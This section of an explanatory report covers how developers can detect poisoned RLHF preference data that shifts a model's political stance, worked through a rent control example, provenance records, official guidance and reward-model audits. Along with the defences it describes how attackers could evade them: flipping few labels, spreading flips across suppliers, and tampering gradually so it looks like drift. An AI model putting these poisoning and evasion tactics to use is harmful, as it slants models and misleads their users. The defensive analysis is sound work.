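To shift a model's position, an attacker has to change the balance of the labels, and a developer can measure that balance without judging any single label. Nobody appears to have published a test of such checks on political preference data, so the figures below are only calculations from the rent control example.

The most direct check is to have trusted annotators relabel a random sample of the issue pairs. Suppose they relabel 50 of the 220 and, like the original annotators, prefer the cap 20% of the time, while the stored labels mark it as preferred 50% of the time. The standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so a 30-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The two sets of labels would also agree on only about half of the pairs, whereas two sets of honest labels would agree on about 68%. This check shows that something has changed the data on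 this issue, but it doesn't identify which pairs are responsible.

But the new annotators need to resemble the original ones. If the original annotators were mostly tenants and the new ones mostly landlords, their labels could differ without any tampering. Repeating items also does little to check an AI judge, because a slanted judge will tend to give the same answer again.

Comparing sources works well when the tampering is concentrated in one of them. If two suppliers each provided 110 of the pairs and all 66 flips are in one supplier's half, the cap wins 80% of that supplier's pairs and 20% of the other's. If the attacker spread the flips evenly, the cap would win 50% of each supplier's pairs, and comparing them would not help find the tampering.

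Comparing annotators is harder, because people's opinions are consistent. Suppose 40 annotators each labelled five or six of the pairs, and eight honest annotators who support rent caps chose the answer in favour every time. Treating labels as random draws with a 20% chance of favouring the cap would make these eight look very suspicious, since the probability of choosing it five times out of five would be about 1 in 3,000. To produce the 66 flips, an attacker would have to recruit about 12 of the other 32 annotators, and each recruit's record would look the same as a sincere supporter's. The recruits would be easier to spot if they had all joined in the same week or took an unusual interest in a single topic.

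Timing can also expose injected pairs. If the 220 honest pairs arrived at a steady five a week for 44 weeks, a single burst of the 132 injected pairs needed for a tie would be obvious. Spread over the same period, the injected pairs would add only three a week, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A burst can have an innocent cause, since people ask more about rents when a referendum is coming. It is more suspicious if nearly all the new pairs favour one side and other sources show no such swing. All these comparisons require unaltered records of who supplied each label and when.

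An attacker willing to accept a smaller shift could stay below the threshold of any of these checks. Flipping 20 labels instead of 66 raises the cap's share of wins from 20% to 29%. Relabelling 50 pairs would probably miss this change, and relabelling all 220 would only just detect it. The 20 flips would cut the opposing answer's lead in reward by more than a third, though they would not produce a tie.

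## What can supplier records and tests of the trained model reveal?

Good supplier records can show that someone changed a preference dataset after its supplier released it, but they can't show that the annotators judged honestly. Tests of the trained model can reveal a shift in its positions regardless of who caused it, as long as the tester asks about the affected issue. A developer who has both can notice, for example, that the model's support for a rent cap has risen sharply, trace the change to one supplier, remove that supplier's preference pairs and retrain the model.

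### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one label in a dataset of 44,000 pairs produces a completely different code. A developer who downloads a copy can compare its hash with the one the original publisher posted, which takes seconds. If someone who republished the data flipped labels on rent control, the codes won't match. The comparison detects 20 flipped labels as reliably as 66, though statistical checks would probably miss 20.

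An attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the posted hash too. A digital signature makes this harder because the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The attacker would then have to steal the secret key or work for the publisher.

Neither tool can detect anything that happened before the publisher signed the data. If an annotator deliberately chose the worse answer, or Reddit users rigged the votes, the signature would still be valid. It would also be valid if the data contained honest mistakes. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), for example, reports 3,873 flawed records in the training data of HH-RLHF. A dishonest training platform would also escape detection, because it could verify the hash and then flip labels just before training.

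### A record for one preference pair

One hash for a whole dataset shows that something changed, but not what changed or who was responsible. To find that out, the developer needs a record for each pair. The table gives an invented example.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the prompt | A user typed it into the developer's chatbot on 3 March |
| Source of the first response | Version 4.1 of the developer's model |
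| Source of the second response | Contractor 208 |
| Label | Annotator 17 preferred the second response at 14:02 on 9 March, using version 6 of the instructions |
| Supplier | Vendor C, delivery 12 |
| Later edits | Editor 4 removed a street address from the prompt on 11 March |
| Signatures | Vendor C for the original, editor 4 for the edit |

Records for 44,000 pairs would take up only 22 megabytes at half a kilobyte each, but the information is harder to get. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets available to researchers often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the annotators. Logs of who received which tasks are often missing too. Even a complete record is only as reliable as the vendor's identity checks, since one person could hold several annotator accounts.

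With these records, the developer can delete every pair from vendor C and train again from the saved reference model. The US standards agency NIST (2025), discussing privacy, calls this kind of retraining exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model to remove the data's influence, which takes less computing but gives weaker guarantees.

The saved model has to predate all of vendor C's data. If the developer also used vendor C's chosen responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the reference model has already learned from them, and the developer needs an earlier saved model. A tampered model may also have written or judged responses for later datasets. The developer can find those preference pairs only if the records include the exact version of each model used.

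### What official guidance and law ask for

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, explicitly covers preference data. The agencies advise developers to verify datasets used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with digital signatures, and to have whoever changes the data sign the revision. They also recommend a ledger in which nobody can overwrite earlier entries. If the database fails a certificate check before training, they advise the developer to abort the run and audit the data.

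Buyers should also consider asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no material they know to be compromised, though a supplier who hasn't noticed a dishonest annotator could sign in good faith.

The NSA and its partners acknowledge that provenance information does not establish whether content is true. Their advice on finding poisoned data includes anomaly detection and fact-checking, which suit false claims better than political labels. A preference label on an answer about rent control, for example, may have no true answer to be checked against.

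One of their warnings does apply to public preference data. Attackers can edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, and by one estimate could have poisoned 6.5% of it this way. Similarly, people could rig forum votes just before a dataset builder collects them. Collecting pages in a random order would make either attack harder to time.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning notes that developers may deliberately gather RLHF data from many people. Its suggested defences against data poisoning include verifying hashes and filtering the data, but it warns that poisoned examples may be very difficult to find in a large collection.

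The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its provision on data poisoning is narrow. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page applies to high-risk systems and requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. It does not mention preference data, though "training data" seems broad enough to include it. The article concerns interference by "unauthorised third parties", which excludes a developer who slants its own model. It is unclear whether the phrase includes a paid annotator whom the developer has authorised to supply labels.

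According to the National Law Review, high-risk uses under the EU AI Act include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A general chatbot probably doesn't become high-risk because people ask it about politics. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The postponement does not apply to Article 55, which sets separate requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines that article.

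Detailed annotator records also raise a privacy problem. A record of how an annotator judged answers on rents, abortion and migration may reveal their political opinions, which EU law treats as sensitive data. The amendment lets developers process sensitive data to detect and correct certain harmful biases, but only in exceptional cases and with safeguards such as using pseudonyms and deleting the data afterwards. It is uncertain whether a search for political tampering would qualify.

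### Testing the reward model

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs held out of training and count how often it agrees with the labels. Tampering barely affects this score. The table shows results from Baumgärtner and colleagues on both of their datasets, averaged over their six names. The last column gives results from their test on paired texts about the same name, one in each tone.

| Dataset | Tone the attacker wanted | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, clean → tampered | Preferred the attacker's tone, clean → tampered |
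|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Favourable | 71.8% → 71.8% | 64.4% → 95.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Critical | 71.8% → 71.9% | 35.0% → 88.2% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Favourable | 72.6% → 72.8% | 46.5% → 91.4% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Critical | 72.6% → 72.6% | 52.2% → 92.1% |

The ordinary test would be even less useful for a single issue. In the rent control example, pairs about rent control make up 0.5% of the data, so a test set of 2,300 pairs would contain about 12 of them. After the 66 flips, the reward model would agree with 50% of the honest labels on rent control instead of 80%. This would lower its overall accuracy by 0.15 points, which is well below the test's standard error of about 0.9 points.

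The paired test exposed the same tampering clearly, but the tester has to know which name to ask about. A political version needs matched statements on many issues. The public set from Fulay and colleagues would work, because they told the model that wrote it to keep the two statements in each pair similar in style and length. Scoring all 13,855 pairs should take minutes on one graphics processor, because the reward model doesn't generate any text.

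The developer should compare the scores with those of an earlier, trusted reward model, because untampered reward models usually lean left, by an amount that varies by issue. In Fulay and colleagues' combined results for three public reward models, right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 points higher than left-leaning ones on taxation and about 1.4 points lower on climate change. The 66 flips would move the gap on rent control by about 1.4 points, so a tampered model's gap on that issue might look no more unusual than an untampered model's gap on another.

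DPO has no separate reward model to audit, but the developer can use the formula behind DPO to calculate an equivalent score for each statement from the trained and reference models.

This audit would miss tampering that concerned an issue not covered by the statements, such as a new local referendum, or whose effect depended on a trigger phrase. It would also miss a slant that entered only through the SFT data, because the reward model might be clean. A changed score also doesn't prove that the model's answers have changed, as Wu and colleagues' experiment showed.

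### Leaving out one supplier

A more direct test is to train the model with and without one supplier's data and compare the two versions' positions. No published study appears to have done this for a political issue, but the rent control example shows what a developer might find.

Suppose five suppliers each provided 44 of the 220 issue pairs, and the cap originally won 20% of each supplier's pairs. One supplier then flips every label that went against the cap, which raises the cap's share of all the pairs to 36%. That share returns to 20% if the dishonest supplier's data is removed, but rises to 40% if an honest supplier's data is removed instead. The dishonest supplier stands out because removing its data changes the share by 16 points, compared with 4 points for any of the others.

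With only two suppliers, the test would show that they disagree but not which one is honest. Even with five, an unusual result is not proof of tampering, because honest annotators also differ. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators from RLHF data with no planted attack. This reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing an equal number of pairs at random is a useful control, because it shows how much of the change comes from having less data.

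This check takes the most computation. Testing five suppliers requires six versions of the model, or 18 training runs if the developer trains each version with three random seeds. The developer can use less computation by first retraining only the reward model and scoring the matched statements. Influence functions could take even less. Min and colleagues used them on individual pairs, and adding up the scores of one supplier's pairs would give a rough estimate of the effect of removing them all.

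Like a simple comparison of suppliers' labels, this test could miss tampering by an attacker who can reach the combined dataset and spreads the flips evenly across suppliers. It could also miss the slant of an AI judge that labels every supplier's pairs.

### Testing after each delivery

Developers who receive data in batches can measure the model's positions before and after adding each one. The NSA and its partners recommend validating a system again whenever new data or user feedback enters it. NIST cites Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which learned from Twitter users in real time in 2016, with no pause for such checks. Users poisoned it, and Microsoft had to take it down within 24 hours. Tay did not learn from preference pairs, but developers who train a model continuously on thumbs-up ratings would have just as little time to test it.

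This check takes at least one training run per delivery, plus enough questions to separate a real shift from measurement noise. A developer who tests 20 issues after each of 12 deliveries makes 240 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, about 12 of them will look statistically significant by chance. Dividing the threshold by 240 corrects for this but makes the test less sensitive. With 200 independent prompts per issue, the smallest difference that counts as significant rises from 10 points to about 19, or from 7 to 13 if both models answer the same prompts.

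Gradual tampering could therefore go unnoticed. If the 66 flips were spread over 12 deliveries, each delivery would add only 2.5 points to the cap's share of wins. The NSA and its partners regard abrupt changes as more likely to be attacks and slow ones as more likely to be natural drift, so slow tampering could be mistaken for drift. To catch it, the developer should also compare each new model with a fixed one from before the first delivery. That comparison would cover the full 30-point change in the labels, though honest changes would also build up over the same period.

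A sudden shift can also have an innocent cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could change what a whole group of annotators rewards, and that averaging their labels would not remove the effect. They have not yet tested this. If they are right, a change in a vendor's workload between deliveries might make its data look tampered with.

### Using separate data for the reward model

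Training the reward model on data from a separate, trusted source can limit the damage even if the developer never finds the tampered pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues approximated this by having a clean reward model choose among the tampered language models' answers. It rarely chose an answer containing the attacker's mention until most of the answers had it. But they did not retrain the language models on those choices, so the experiment does not show how well the attack would have worked if the reward model had been clean from the start.

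The protection may also depend on the data. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used clean reward models to compare injected answers with the original chosen ones, the model for HH-RLHF scored the injected answer higher 22% of the time, and the model for the Stanford data did so 65% of the time. PaLM 2 wrote the injected answers and Reddit users wrote the Stanford originals, so the Stanford reward model may have scored the injected answers higher because they were better written.

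For a political position, the result would depend on which side the reward model favours, and how strongly. Suppose tampered SFT examples raise the share of answers favouring a rent cap from 25% to 50%. If the trusted reward model favours the cap in only 20% of comparisons, then under a simple model of Best-of-N it would pick an answer favouring the cap about 20% of the time. A reward model that favoured neither side would pick such an answer half the time, leaving the share at the attacker's 50%.

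The main drawback of this defence is that it needs a second supply of preference pairs from an independent source. Two vendors who use the same AI judge could pass on the same slant. An attacker who gains access to the reward model's own data source also gets past the defence. The defence helps less with DPO, which trains on the pairs directly.

Developers can also have different people write the prompts and rank the answers, as Rando and Tramèr suggest. In HH-RLHF, the same person did both. Separating the jobs would make it harder to plant a trigger phrase, because an attacker would no longer control both the prompt and the label. It would do little to stop an annotator who wants to promote a rent cap, because they could wait for questions about rents and choose the answers that favour a cap.
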